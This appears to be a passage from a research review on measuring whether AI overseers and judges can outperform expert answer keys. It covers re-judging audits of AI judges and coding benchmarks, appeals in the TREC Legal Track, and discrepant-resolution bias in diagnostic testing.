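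No panel can detect a mistake that the whole field makes. To detect one, someone would have to carry out both projects in a pair and compare the results. The researchers judged each proposal as a four-month project for two people, so a single pair would take sixteen person-months of work.

### Whether overseers have passed the experts

None of these experiments shows an overseer to be more accurate than the people who wrote the answer key. Bowman and colleagues' participants scored below the estimates for experts, even after a generous allowance for flawed questions. Kenton and colleagues mostly chose judges weaker than the models they were judging. On *TASTE*, the best model agreed with the researchers' labels less often than other researchers did. Overseers certainly lose points for correct disagreement in individual cases, but the claim that they will lose many points this way remains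 a prediction about better overseers.

The experiments were unlikely to show more than this, because a score against the experts' answers alone can't show that someone has become more accurate than the experts.

A test that scores results, rather than agreement with an expert answer key, can show whether a model outperforms experts. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and 24 human experts open-ended problems in AI research. The models chose the experiments and interpreted the outcomes, while a separate coding agent did the programming. Sherburn compared how much computing the models and experts needed to reach the same result. The best model, Opus 5.5, beat the standard set by the best expert attempt on each of the eight tasks, with an estimated efficiency 2.3 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Planning one's own experiments is a different skill from judging someone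 else's work, so this doesn't show that Opus 5.5 would be a better overseer than the experts. But it makes it risky to assume that a model is wrong whenever it disagrees with experts about research.

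## What re-judging disputed items has found

Researchers who study AI judges, fact-checkers and coding models have often asked people to re-judge the items on which the AI disagreed with the supplied answer. The share of these disputes in which people sided with the AI ranged from less than one in ten to nearly nine in ten. Most of these audits did not re-judge the items on which the AI matched the supplied answer, which limits what can be concluded from their results.

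### Two AI judges on three test sets

The most informative audit is in Li and colleagues' comparison of AI judges, which covers 990 items from three test sets. In RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two chatbot responses. JudgeBench also pairs responses, but to hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, where one response is supposed to be objectively correct. The third set is the 240 HaluEval answers described earlier. The team re-judged every item that JEV or GPT-6 got wrong according to the labels, plus twenty that both got right.

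| | RewardBench | JudgeBench | HaluEval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items covered | 400 | 350 | 240 | 990 |
| Re-judged: one judge matched the label | 29 | 69 | 10 | 108 |
| Re-judged: neither judge matched it | 14 | 15 | 26 | 55 |
| Re-judged: both matched it | 7 | 7 | 6 | 20 |
| GPT-6's lead by the labels (points) | 1.3 | 14.6 | −0.8 | |
| GPT-6's lead by human verdicts (points) | 3.0 | 16.0 | 2.5 | |

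The annotator, a member of the research team, saw the question, the two responses or the single answer, and any evidence that came with it. The annotator did not see the labels, the judges' verdicts or which of the three groups an item belonged to, and the team shuffled the order of paired responses. The annotator could use reference works, calculators and code, but no AI assistant. The annotator could also answer "both acceptable", "neither acceptable" or "cannot determine", which left 36 of the 183 items undecided.

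Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, judged the same items under the same blinding in place of the planned second human annotator. One of the paper's authors then decided the 39 items on which the model and the human annotator differed. The model and the annotator agreed on only 58% of RewardBench items, compared with 84% for JudgeBench and 93% for HaluEval, so the human verdicts on RewardBench are less reliable. Nobody reviewed the verdicts on which the model and the annotator agreed.

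On HaluEval, the human verdicts reversed the ranking of JEV and GPT-6. JEV scored 87.5% and GPT-6 86.7% by the labels, but 95.8% and 98.3% by the human verdicts. The order changed because of the ten answers on which the judges disagreed. By the labels, JEV was right on six of these and GPT-6 on four. The humans overturned four of those labels, which left JEV right on two and GPT-6 on eight. The other corrections did not affect the ranking. Of the 26 answers that both judges had "missed" according to the labels, the humans decided 24 in the judges' favor, which raised both scores by ten points.

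The corrections also reversed the ranking of the two judges' stated probabilities. On the Brier score, which penalizes confident mistakes and is better when lower, JEV went from 0.176 to 0.062 and GPT-6 from 0.245 to 0.032. GPT-6 had looked overconfident mainly because it was sure of correct answers that the key had counted as wrong.

The reversal is easy to overstate, because JEV led by only two answers when scored against the labels. When Li and colleagues ran all 3,000 HaluEval answers, GPT-6 scored higher against the labels, 88.4% to 87.3%, so a researcher with the larger test would have picked the better judge without re-judging anything.

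JudgeBench shows the opposite pattern. GPT-6 was far ahead of JEV by the original labels and remained so after humans re-judged the disputed items. Of the 69 items on which the two judges disagreed, the humans gave 57 to GPT-6 and one to JEV, and left 11 undecided. GPT-6's lead grew from 14.6 to 16.0 points, mostly because undecided items count for neither judge. JEV was correct on nine of the 69 by the original labels, and the humans left seven of those nine undecided. If undecided items keep their original labels, the lead is 15.1 points.

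GPT-6 was found correct in 28 of its 32 disputes with the labels on HaluEval, but in only 2 of 24 on JudgeBench, where another 17 were undecided. The judge and the annotator were the same for both test sets, so the difference must come from the questions and their labels. An overseer's success rate in disputes with one answer key therefore can't be assumed to hold for another.

The team re-judged only 20 of the 827 items on which both judges matched the label, so the audit provides little evidence about that group. The humans confirmed the label on 18 and were undecided on two, which is reassuring but still consistent with an error rate of up to about 14%. Correcting any errors there would lower both judges' accuracy by the same amount, so the comparison between JEV and GPT-6 wouldn't change, but their corrected scores of 95.8% and 98.3% are probably somewhat too high. The errors would also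 matter if anyone used the corrected labels to rank the other fifteen judges in the study, because a judge that caught a wrong label JEV and GPT-6 had both accepted would still be marked wrong.

The audit has two further limits. The annotator knew the purpose of the study, and the author who settled the doubtful items had seen the overall results so far, though not which verdict would help which judge. Both overseers were also machines, so the audit is only indirect evidence about people who work with AI help.

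### Is choosing disagreements a conservative test?

In qualitative coding, researchers read passages and mark which themes each one contains. Zhao and Liu (2025), in *A Confidence–Diversity Framework for Calibrating AI Judgement in Accessible Qualitative Coding Tasks*, had eight versions of commercial AI models code 71 interview passages for ten themes. Three experts then reviewed 266 instances in which models disagreed with the original human codes. They upheld the AI panel's majority view in 87.6% of them, one of the highest success rates reported for AI in such disputes. Zhao and Liu describe the review as independent but do not mention hiding the human or AI codes from the experts.

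They call this "a conservative test of AI reliability" because it concentrates on likely AI errors instead of random passages. It is conservative in one respect, since experts should uphold a smaller share of the AI's disputed codes than of all its codes. The 87.6% figure therefore probably underestimates how often the panel is right overall.

But Zhao and Liu also use the audit to revise their estimate of the AI's accuracy, and conclude that the audit cut the estimated gap between AI and ideal human coding by 67%. Reviewing only disagreements biases that estimate in the AI's favor. Because every code is a yes or a no, the AI's measured accuracy rises when the experts side with it and stays the same when they side with the human coder. It could not fall, because the experts never reviewed the codes that the AI and the human both got wrong.

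Disputes are a fair basis for the narrower question of whether the panel or the original coders were right more often, because with any two-option key, the side that wins more of the disputes is more accurate. The panel did very well by that standard if the 266 instances are separate disputes between the panel and the coders, but they may not be. The paper gives the audited share as 4.7%, which matches 266 out of the eight models' 5,680 individual decisions. A single passage and theme could then account for up to eight of the 266. Some instances may also involve one model that disagreed with both the human coder and the other models, in which case upholding the panel means upholding the human coder.

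The comparison with human coders has another weakness. Zhao and Liu say that the AI panel halves the error rate, from 11.4% for a pair of human coders to 6.3%, but the 11.4% is how often the two coders disagreed with each other. If their errors were independent, the calculation applied earlier to *TASTE* puts each coder's error rate at about 6%, so a single coder was about as accurate as the panel of eight models.

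A second audit in the same study is better evidence of reliability because it included codes that nobody disputed, so it could have revealed mistakes that the AI and the original coders shared. Trained researchers coded a random 20% sample from each level of the proposed review process, without knowing which model was involved. They overturned fewer than 5% of the codes that the process would accept with no human review.

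### Fact-checkers against human labels

An influential early result comes from *Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a fact-checking system called SAFE. SAFE splits a long answer into single claims and has a language model check each one with Google Search. Its verdicts matched crowd workers' labels on 72% of about 16,000 claims. The researchers then examined a random 100 of the disagreements themselves and found that SAFE was right on 76.

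If that share held for all the disagreements, SAFE would have been right and the crowd label wrong on about a fifth of all the claims. That is a high error rate, but the labels came from crowd workers, so the result is weak evidence of how SAFE would compare with experts. The audit also didn't examine the 72% of claims on which SAFE and the crowd workers agreed, so it doesn't measure SAFE's overall accuracy.

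Later work found that SAFE also makes mistakes. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports that SAFE relies on short search-engine snippets, which often repeat each other and leave out context. In one case, misleading snippets led SAFE to accept the claim that the film *City of God* had 50 Academy Award nominations. The paper introduces a rival checker, BAFE, which agrees with human annotators more often than SAFE does. In both of the paper's worked examples, BAFE was right and SAFE was wrong, so the examples show how SAFE fails but not how often. BAFE's higher agreement with human annotators is also weak evidence of accuracy if their labels are as unreliable as the crowd's labels were in the SAFE study.

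Nahum and colleagues re-judged disputes over whether a text agrees with its source, and AI models did less well in these. A panel of four models, GPT-4, PaLM2, Mistral and Llama 3, labeled 640 examples. Two of the paper's authors then re-judged those on which the panel disagreed with the original label, without seeing the label or the panel's answer. They agreed with each other on only 76% of these examples at first, and on 93% after discussion. The published rates imply that they sided with the panel in about 46% of the disputes, ranging from 28% on a set of paraphrases to 62% on a set of dialogues. But when the panel's confidence was above 95%, over two-thirds of the disputed labels turned out to be wrong.

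The new labels changed the ranking of nine models. GPT-4 rose from third to first and PaLM2 from sixth to third, while DeBERTa-v3, a small model trained on the original kind of labels, fell from second to eighth. GPT-4 and PaLM2 were on the panel used to choose which labels to reopen. DeBERTa-v3 was not, so if it correctly disagreed with a label that the panel accepted, the wrong label stayed in place. This may explain a little of the change in ranking, but probably not most of it, because GPT-4o was not on the panel either and its score rose by 12%, nearly as much as GPT-4's 15%.

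### Tests that models kept failing

A quick way to look for mistakes in an answer key is to check the questions that almost every model gets wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests AI models on statistics exams, used this method. Before scoring the models, the researchers went back to the original exam materials to check every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. They found two wrong answers in the key, both among the 25 multiple-choice questions of a high school exam. This check would have missed any wrong answer in the key that two or more models also gave.

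OpenAI has done the same on a larger scale with programming tests. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a real problem in open-source software. Automated tests, which the repaired program must pass, take the place of an answer key. Three software engineers had reviewed each task before the set came out in 2024. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

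OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). Some tests required details missing from the task description, such as a function called "get_annotation" that a correct repair doesn't need. Others checked for fixes to problems that the description didn't mention.

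A model that failed those 82 tasks and solved all the others would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. Many of the leading models' remaining failures may therefore have been correct solutions that the tests rejected.

The audit looked only at tasks that o3 struggled with, so it was poorly suited to finding the opposite fault, tests so lenient that they pass faulty programs. Unfair tests also hurt some models more than others. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning mentioned a setting that was introduced in a later version of the software and that the task description does not call for, so it had evidently seen the release notes in training. A better programmer without that knowledge would fail the task. The score then rewards memory of the flawed test, much as protocol A's score rewarded agreement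 with the flawed key.

A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, covers SWE-Bench Pro, the harder set that the company had recommended as a replacement. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming a view from the problem, the tests and the reference solution before they could consult the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34% of the public tasks. In a parallel review, a researcher made the final decision on reports from AI agents and judged 200 tasks broken.

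This time the reviewers did find lenient tests, which were their most common complaint about 9.4% of all the tasks. The scores also suggest that models benefit from some of the faults. The top model passed 80.3% of the tasks, or 587, but only 482 tasks are not on the engineers' broken list, so it must have passed at least 105 that the engineers considered broken. Repairing the set could therefore lower some scores as well as raise others, which an audit of failures could not have revealed.

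Even the wider audit left out the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, and the 34% figure is calculated as if all of them were sound. Because the engineers saw only flagged tasks, there is no way to tell how often they would have found fault with an unflagged one.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Some tests are filtered in a way that favors disagreements with the answer key before anyone audits them. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 2,500 very hard questions from specialists and discarded exact-answer questions that leading models got right. A question with a wrong official answer is likely to survive that filter, because models seldom give the same wrong answer as its author. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter then keeps 190 sound questions and all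 50 flawed ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to 21%.

The exam's reviewers could not have caught every error, because they spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used human reviewers and AI to compare the biology and chemistry answers with published research. It found about 29% of them wrong or misleading. Scale AI, one of the exam's two organizers, put the figure at 18% after its own checks. Both figures are high, and the gap between them shows how much the result depends on who checks the answers and whether a misleading answer counts as an error.

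For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) reviewed the entire exam, including questions where models had matched the official answer. Outside experts assessed each question, its official answer and the worked solution, and leading models attempted every question eight times. Staff experts then made the final decision using both kinds of evidence. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143, and set aside 689 that they could not settle. Many of the 1,143 needed changes only to the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. The published results imply that the question or the answer changed on roughly a quarter of the exam.

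On the corrected exam, the seven models whose scores the paper gives gained between 8 and 12 points, and their order stayed the same except that a tie between two of them broke. The order did change on the questions whose wording or answer the experts had revised, where GPT-5.2 rose from third place, with 14%, to first, with 52%. The models' scores on those questions also became much closer together, and GPT-5.2's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 is only 2.3 points, which could be chance.

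These gains reflect more than the correction of the key. Some questions also became clearer or gained missing information, so the models were partly taking an easier test. Unlike the annotators in Li and colleagues' audit, the reviewers knew the official answer and the models' answers when they ruled.

Still, reviewing every question turned up problems that an audit of failures would miss. Before the revision, the models scored between 8% and 20% on the questions whose wording or answers were later changed, so checking only one model's failures would have missed up to a fifth of those questions.

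### A re-annotation that did not start from disputes

Search engine researchers have long re-judged their answer keys without reference to what any particular system got wrong. They test search systems on shared collections, where the answer key is a set of assessors' grades for how relevant each text is to each query. Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, regraded one of the most popular, the Deep Learning collection from the 2019 Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). It has 43 queries and uses grades from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a perfect match).

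The team selected every passage with an original grade of 1 or higher, plus a sample of those with a 0. Eight researchers regraded them, two per query. They knew that earlier assessors had graded the passages but could not see those grades. They could look up unfamiliar subjects only through a search engine the team had chosen, to keep them from finding the original grades.

The new grades often differed from the old. Cohen's kappa between the new and original graders was between 0.11 and 0.19, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When the team reduced the grades to relevant or not relevant, kappa rose only to about 0.3. The new graders gave a higher grade to 13% of 800 passages that the original graders had called irrelevant.

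Despite this, the ranking of search systems hardly changed. The ranking under the new grades had a Kendall correlation of 0.88 with the original, so about 94% of pairs of systems stayed in the same order. Earlier studies of older collections had found much the same.

The exceptions matter more for AI oversight than the average does. Most of the changes in rank were among systems built on large language models or trained to imitate them. For example, systems that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a traditional keyword search tended to fall, while some smaller neural models rose. The overall correlation can be high when a collection includes many older and clearly weaker systems, even if the order near the top is unsettled.

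Parry and colleagues suspect that some newer systems have adapted to the original assessors' preferences, because developers have used the same collection for years to choose and train models. To estimate the highest reasonable score, they treated their own graders as search systems and scored them against the original grades. The graders' combined judgments scored about 0.81, where 1 is perfect, and the best AI systems already score between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 might have become better at predicting what the 2019 assessors liked without being more useful to anyone else.

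The regrading by Parry and colleagues tests whether a ranking of systems holds when the assessors change. It held for most systems, and the doubtful cases were largely the ones closest to human performance. The regrading cannot establish which set of grades is right, and Parry and colleagues don't claim that it does. A query like "dog day afternoon meaning" could refer to the phrase or to the film, and the collection doesn't record which the user meant. The two sets of grades often reflect equally reasonable readings of the same query.

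## What happened when tested teams could appeal

An appeal lets the tested party choose which labels to reopen, whereas researchers chose them in the audits described so far. The Legal Track of the Text REtrieval Conference, an annual contest for systems that search legal evidence, let entrants appeal in 2008 and 2009. In 2009 the appeals changed the winner on three of the seven searches.

The contest imitates discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which one side requests documents and the other must find and hand over everything that fits the request. Lawyers often hire companies to do the searching.

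### How the contest worked

*Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes a contest in which eight commercial and three academic teams searched 569,034 email messages from the energy company Enron for documents that fitted seven requests from the same invented lawsuit. A senior lawyer called the Topic Authority decided what counted as relevant to each request.

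1. Each team could question the Topic Authority, normally for up to ten hours, and then marked every message in the collection as relevant or not.
2. The organizers grouped the messages by which teams had submitted them as relevant. Four entries give 16 groups, from messages that every team submitted to messages that none did. The organizers drew a random sample from each group.
3. Assessors labeled the sampled documents, using guidelines based largely on the Topic Authority's answers to the teams. Some assessors were professional reviewers and others were volunteers, mostly law students.
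4. Each team received these first-pass labels and its provisional scores. It could appeal any label it thought wrong, with written reasons.
5. The Topic Authority made a final ruling on every appealed document. Labels that nobody appealed stayed as they were.
6. The organizers used the sample to estimate each team's recall (the share of all relevant messages that it found) and precision (the share of its submitted messages that were relevant). They ranked teams by F1, a kind of average that is high only when both are high.

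The first-pass labels were the answer key, the teams were the overseers, and the Topic Authority was the adjudicator.

A single wrong label could matter a lot, because most messages belonged to the group that no team had submitted. On a request about "prepay transactions", a type of commodity deal, each sampled message in that group represented about 292 others. If an assessor wrongly marked one of them relevant, every team seemed to have missed about 292 relevant messages.

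Another task that year had no appeals, and the organizers saw how much such errors could distort an estimate. Based on earlier labels, about 95 documents in the whole collection were relevant to one request. Based on new labels, the estimate was 26,404, mostly because three documents that the organizers thought were not relevant had been labeled relevant.

### How often appeals succeeded

Grossman and Cormack (2011) report in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* that assessors reviewed 49,285 documents in the 2009 contest. Teams appealed 2,976 of the labels, and the Topic Authorities overturned 2,652 (89%) of those.

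| First-pass label | Documents | Appealed | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 5,386 | 1,658 (31%) | 1,552 (29%) |
| Not relevant | 41,913 | 1,312 (3%) | 1,100 (3%) |

The rows add up to slightly less than the totals, mainly because assessors could not judge about 2,000 documents, such as those with missing images or more than 300 pages.

Teams were about ten times as likely to appeal a "relevant" label as a "not relevant" one, but assessors made mistakes with both labels. They missed 22% of the documents that ended up as relevant. They wrongly marked as relevant fewer than 4% of the documents that ended up as not relevant, but there were so many such documents that these mistakes made up 29% of all "relevant" labels.

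The errors were spread very unevenly across the requests. *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012), the journal version of the study, reports that 60% of "relevant" labels were overturned for prepay transactions and 54% for energy schedules, but only 2.5% for football and football gambling. The appeals also exposed an assessor who had marked 64% of a batch relevant to prepay transactions, when the average for other batches was 9%. Some of the documents marked relevant were about football, so the assessor may have been looking for documents that fitted any of the seven requests. The organizers discarded the batch.

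*Overview of the TREC 2008 Legal Track* (Oard, Hedin and colleagues, 2008) describes stricter rules for that year's contest. A team could appeal only if a label contradicted specific guidance from the Topic Authority or was plainly inconsistent with another label, for example if assessors had labeled two copies of a document differently. Teams made 966 appeals and won 762 (78.9%). All but 16 appeals concerned a single request, about the marketing of cigarettes in shops.

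### Were the rulings right?

A high success rate might only mean that the Topic Authorities agreed too readily with whoever appealed. It might also mean that many of the documents could reasonably have been labeled either way, as Grossman and Cormack expected. They took up to 50 overturned labels of each kind from each request, 623 documents in all. One of the two researchers compared each document with the request and its guidelines.

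They judged nearly 90% of the rulings clearly right, about 5% clearly wrong, and about 5% arguable. Many of the original mistakes were obvious. On a request about destroying documents, an assessor had rejected an email whose writer planned to be shredding until 11 a.m. On the football request, another had rejected a demand for $80 in fantasy football dues. The Topic Authorities also wrote in their reflections for the TREC Legal Track that the assessors had made "many flagrant errors".

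Neither researcher was independent of the contest, as they acknowledge. Grossman had been the Topic Authority for the request about destroying documents. Cormack worked at the University of Waterloo and had taken part in the 2009 track. Waterloo's team had appealed half of the overturned labels. They published the documents so that others could check their judgments.

*Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) points to another limitation, which is that teams appealed only the labels they considered indisputably wrong. The documents that Grossman and Cormack examined were therefore unusually clear cases. The labels that teams disagreed with but did not appeal may have included far more borderline cases.

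Grossman and Cormack also tested whether a Topic Authority would make the same ruling twice. Cormack had reviewed 100 of Grossman's rulings and found one clearly wrong and nine arguable. Grossman judged these ten again, in random order and without seeing any earlier label, and repeated the earlier ruling on five, reversed it on three, and called two arguable, an option that had not existed in the contest. These were the most doubtful of the 100 documents, so Grossman would probably have been more consistent on the rest. All three reversals restored the assessor's original label, so the appellants' arguments may have swayed the first rulings, but three documents are too few to tell.

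### How appeals changed the scores

The 2008 appeals raised scores without changing any ranking. On the cigarette request, the four teams' F1 scores rose by 28% to 38%. The contest also scored a pool of results from automatic searches. Nobody filed appeals for this pool, and its score rose by only 6%.

Nearly all the successful appeals on that request helped the company H5, which was already in first place. The number of sampled documents marked relevant rose from 2,112 to 2,638 among those H5 had submitted and fell from 551 to 343 among the rest. Teams won at most 762 appeals, so at least 98% of the overturned labels must have moved toward H5's answers. H5 may have understood the request best, since it had spent about eight hours questioning the Topic Authority and every other team had spent less than two.

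The next year's contest provides a partial check, because new assessors labeled a fresh sample for the same request and nobody could appeal. The five entries finished in the same order as before. But H5's F1 was 0.51, compared with 0.71 after the 2008 appeals and 0.51 before them, according to the published counts. The new assessors may have made similar mistakes to the old ones, or H5 and the Topic Authority may have shared an understanding of the request that the assessors didn't get from the written guidelines.

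In 2009, appeals changed which team won on three requests. Hedin and colleagues publish the number of relevant messages in each group before and after the rulings, which is enough to calculate each team's score without appeals.

| Request | Team | Disputes it appealed | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepay transactions | Clearwell | 17% | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| | Waterloo | 95% | 0.07 | 0.84 |
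| Asset transfers under an accounting rule | Clearwell | 12% | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| | Waterloo | 77% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Energy schedules | Clearwell | 10% | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| | Equivio | 68% | 0.25 | 0.61 |

Each new winner had appealed a larger share of its disputes than any rival. The winners on three other requests, where the leader did not change, had also appealed the largest share. The organizers consider the seventh request's results unreliable because it drew so few appeals.

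Hedin and colleagues found that the share of possible improvement an entry achieved correlated strongly (0.86) with the share of disputes appealed. They caution that appealing may not be the whole cause, because a team that understands what the Topic Authority wants will both search better and choose better appeals. On five of the seven requests, the entry with the highest appeal rate had also agreed best with the assessors' "relevant" labels before the appeals.

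Energy schedules were an exception, since Clearwell had agreed with those labels more closely than Equivio had. But much of Clearwell's lead depended on wrong labels. Of the 955 usable sampled messages that only Clearwell had submitted, assessors marked 417 relevant, but only 157 counted as relevant after the rulings. Equivio had good reason to appeal the "relevant" labels, because each one made it look as if Equivio had missed a relevant message.

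The other 538 labels went against Clearwell, so Equivio had no reason to appeal them. Clearwell appealed few of its own disputes, and the third team, Integreon, appealed nothing, so most of the 538 probably never reached the Topic Authority. If about 160 more of those messages were relevant, Clearwell would regain first place. That seems unlikely, since the Topic Authority rejected most of the messages that even the assessors had accepted. Equivio probably deserved to win, but the appeals tested the labels in Clearwell's favor much more thoroughly than those against it.

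### Who appeals, and what nobody appeals

A team has an incentive to appeal wrong labels that lower its score, but not those that raise it. The usual reply is that rivals can appeal too, and a wrong label that helps one team often hurts another. Rivals' appeals slightly lowered Clearwell's score on energy schedules, even though Clearwell won 84% of its own appeals.

But rivals have to make the effort to appeal. On a request about financial analysts, the company Logik disagreed with 2,517 labels and appealed none of them. The only other entrant, a partnership between a law firm and a software company, appealed about 50 labels for each of its three entries and won nearly every time. The organizers consider these results unreliable because many errors probably remained.

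Five of the 24 entries in the contest made no appeals. But not appealing a label is poor evidence that a team agreed with it. On energy schedules alone, Integreon didn't appeal 2,296 labels it disagreed with, though some of those labels were surely right. Grossman and Cormack's estimate that around 95% of the first-pass labels were accurate assumes that teams mostly agreed with the labels they didn't appeal.

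Teams had to explain their reasons for appealing each document, and some found this burdensome. A team with more staff or money could plausibly contest more labels, but money doesn't explain the whole pattern. Waterloo, a university team, was among the most persistent in appealing, while several companies made no appeals on at least one request.

Teams also knew how likely each document had been to enter the sample, so they could choose the appeals that would affect their scores most. On prepay transactions, a sampled message that no team had submitted counted 47 times as much as one that only Waterloo had submitted. A team short of time would do best to start with wrong "relevant" labels on messages that no team had submitted. Correcting those labels raises every team's recall, so rivals benefit without appealing.

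No team has a reason to appeal when every team matches a wrong label. In 2009, where the teams agreed, the net change in labels on every request was either zero or toward their shared answer. Of the 659 usable sampled messages that every team had submitted, assessors marked 521 relevant, and the number rose to 645 after the appeals. Of the 14,663 that no team had submitted, the number marked relevant fell from 309 to 74, and 55 of those 74 belonged to the request about financial analysts.

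The teams may well have been right almost every time they agreed, but a few shared mistakes could have badly distorted the scores. On prepay transactions, the final labels imply about 1,524 relevant messages in the collection, of which Waterloo found 78%. The sample included 1,855 messages that no team submitted and that the final key counts as not relevant. If just five of those were in fact relevant, the estimated total would nearly double, and Waterloo's recall would drop to 40%. The other teams' recall would fall in the same proportion, so Waterloo would still win, but lawyers who relied on its search would be missing most of the relevant messages. Hedin and colleagues warn that their margins of error assume every unappealed label is correct.

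### Checking a sample instead

The organizers changed the rules the following year, according to *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2010). They sent the Topic Authorities some documents that no team had appealed, along with the appealed ones. Two assessors had independently labeled about a tenth of the sampled messages, and the organizers saw their disagreements as good candidates for a ruling. Teams no longer gave reasons for their appeals, and the Topic Authorities ruled without knowing the original label or whether anyone had appealed it.

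Webber, Oard and colleagues (2010), in *Assessor error in stratified evaluation*, proposed an alternative to relying on appeals. As *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* summarizes it, the authority would check a sample of the assessors' labels, and researchers would estimate error rates from the results. If they draw the sample at random and weight it properly, the estimates don't depend on which teams are diligent about appealing. The sample can also include labels that no team would want to appeal.

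Random checks are an inefficient way to find individual errors. The 2009 Topic Authorities ruled on 2,976 appealed labels and found 2,652 they considered wrong. If they had instead checked 2,976 labels at random, they would have found only about 160 of those errors.

Random checks are also poor at detecting very rare errors. Suppose a Topic Authority checked 200 of the prepay messages that no team had submitted and found none that were relevant. The true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or more than 8,000 missed messages, which is several times the estimated total. Ruling out an error large enough to matter might take hundreds or thousands more checks.

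Appeals find many wrong labels quickly, and organizers can estimate how many remain by checking a random sample. An organizer who has the resources to do both could correct the labels that teams successfully appeal and then sample from the rest, including those on which all the teams agree.

### What carries over to AI overseers

The incentives would be much the same in a test of AI oversight. If an evaluator lets the developers of competing protocols appeal, the developers will contest the labels that lowered their scores. If the key and all the protocols make the same mistake, it will go uncorrected. Appeals would correct even fewer of the key's mistakes if the protocols all used the same AI model, since the protocols would be more likely to make the same mistakes.

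The effort of appealing might matter less for an AI overseer, which could easily write a reasoned appeal for every item it was marked wrong on. The main constraint would then be the adjudicator's time. The seven Topic Authorities of 2009 ruled on an average of 425 documents each, and they would have faced many more if every team had appealed as persistently as Waterloo did on prepay transactions.

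The 89% success rate doesn't apply to answer keys that experts write in their own field. The first-pass assessors were volunteers and contract reviewers applying someone else's definition of relevance, often to unfamiliar subjects. Experts should make fewer glaring mistakes, so a smaller share of appeals against their labels would probably succeed.

Unlike an expert adjudicator, the Topic Authority also set the standard. Cormack and colleagues acknowledge that another lawyer might interpret a request differently. But a company hired to search for documents has to follow its own client's lawyer, so the contest used the Topic Authority's interpretation as the standard. A Topic Authority could misread a document or apply the standard inconsistently, as the repeated rulings suggest, but could not be wrong about what the standard was. Teams could also ask about it in advance, and an appeal was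 partly a prediction of how the Topic Authority would rule.

*TASTE* comes close to this arrangement in its main version, where a model must predict one researcher's ratings. That researcher could settle an appeal by looking at the proposals again. Most answer keys are instead meant to state facts, such as which tax rule applies or whether a proof is valid. On such items, an adjudicator can make the same mistake as the expert who wrote the key, especially if both learned from the same sources. The appeal would then fail even though the overseer was right.

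## Why re-judging only the disagreements biases the result

The TREC appeals of 2008 and 2009, like most audits of AI judges, reviewed a label only when someone disagreed with it. Medical researchers call this discrepant resolution or discrepant analysis, and have argued about it since the 1990s. It usually makes the tested method look better than it is. It can still give the correct difference between two methods if the adjudicator is reliable and both methods are scored against the same corrected key.

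### Infection tests that were better than culture

Discrepant resolution became popular in the study of infections. Laboratories used to detect the bacterium *Chlamydia trachomatis* by growing it in cell culture, which almost never gives a false positive but misses some infections. Newer tests, which look for the bacterium's DNA or proteins, can find infections that culture misses. Alonzo and Pepe (1998) explain in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test* that when culture was used as the answer key, many of the newer tests' "false positives" were real infections, which means the tests were right to disagree with the key.

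Discrepant resolution gives the new test credit for them in three steps.

1. The laboratory tests every specimen with both the new test and culture.
2. It retests the specimens on which the two disagree, using a third test called the resolver.
3. Where the resolver contradicts culture, the researchers replace culture's result with the resolver's. They leave every other result alone and recalculate the new test's figures.

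Those figures are usually sensitivity, the share of infected specimens that the test reports as positive, and specificity, the share of uninfected specimens that it reports as negative. Write *n*₊₋ for the number of specimens that are positive by the new test and negative by culture, and so on, always with the new test first. A third sign gives the resolver's result. Against culture,

sensitivity = *n*₊₊ / (*n*₊₊ + *n*₋₊)

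specificity = *n*₋₋ / (*n*₋₋ + *n*₊₋).

After discrepant resolution,

sensitivity = (*n*₊₊ + *n*₊₋₊) / (*n*₊₊ + *n*₊₋₊ + *n*₋₊₊)

specificity = (*n*₋₋ + *n*₋₊₋) / (*n*₋₋ + *n*₋₊₋ + *n*₊₋₋).

Alonzo and Pepe apply these formulas to data from 324 men and women at two clinics in China and Taiwan. The new test was an enzyme immunoassay (EIA), which detects the bacterium's proteins. The resolver was PCR, which copies and detects its DNA.

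| EIA | Culture | Specimens | Positive by PCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 20 | not used |
| Positive | Negative | 7 | 4 |
| Negative | Positive | 3 | 2 |
| Negative | Negative | 294 | 2 |

Against culture, EIA found 20 of 23 infections, a sensitivity of 87.0%. After discrepant resolution it found 24 of 26, or 92.3%.

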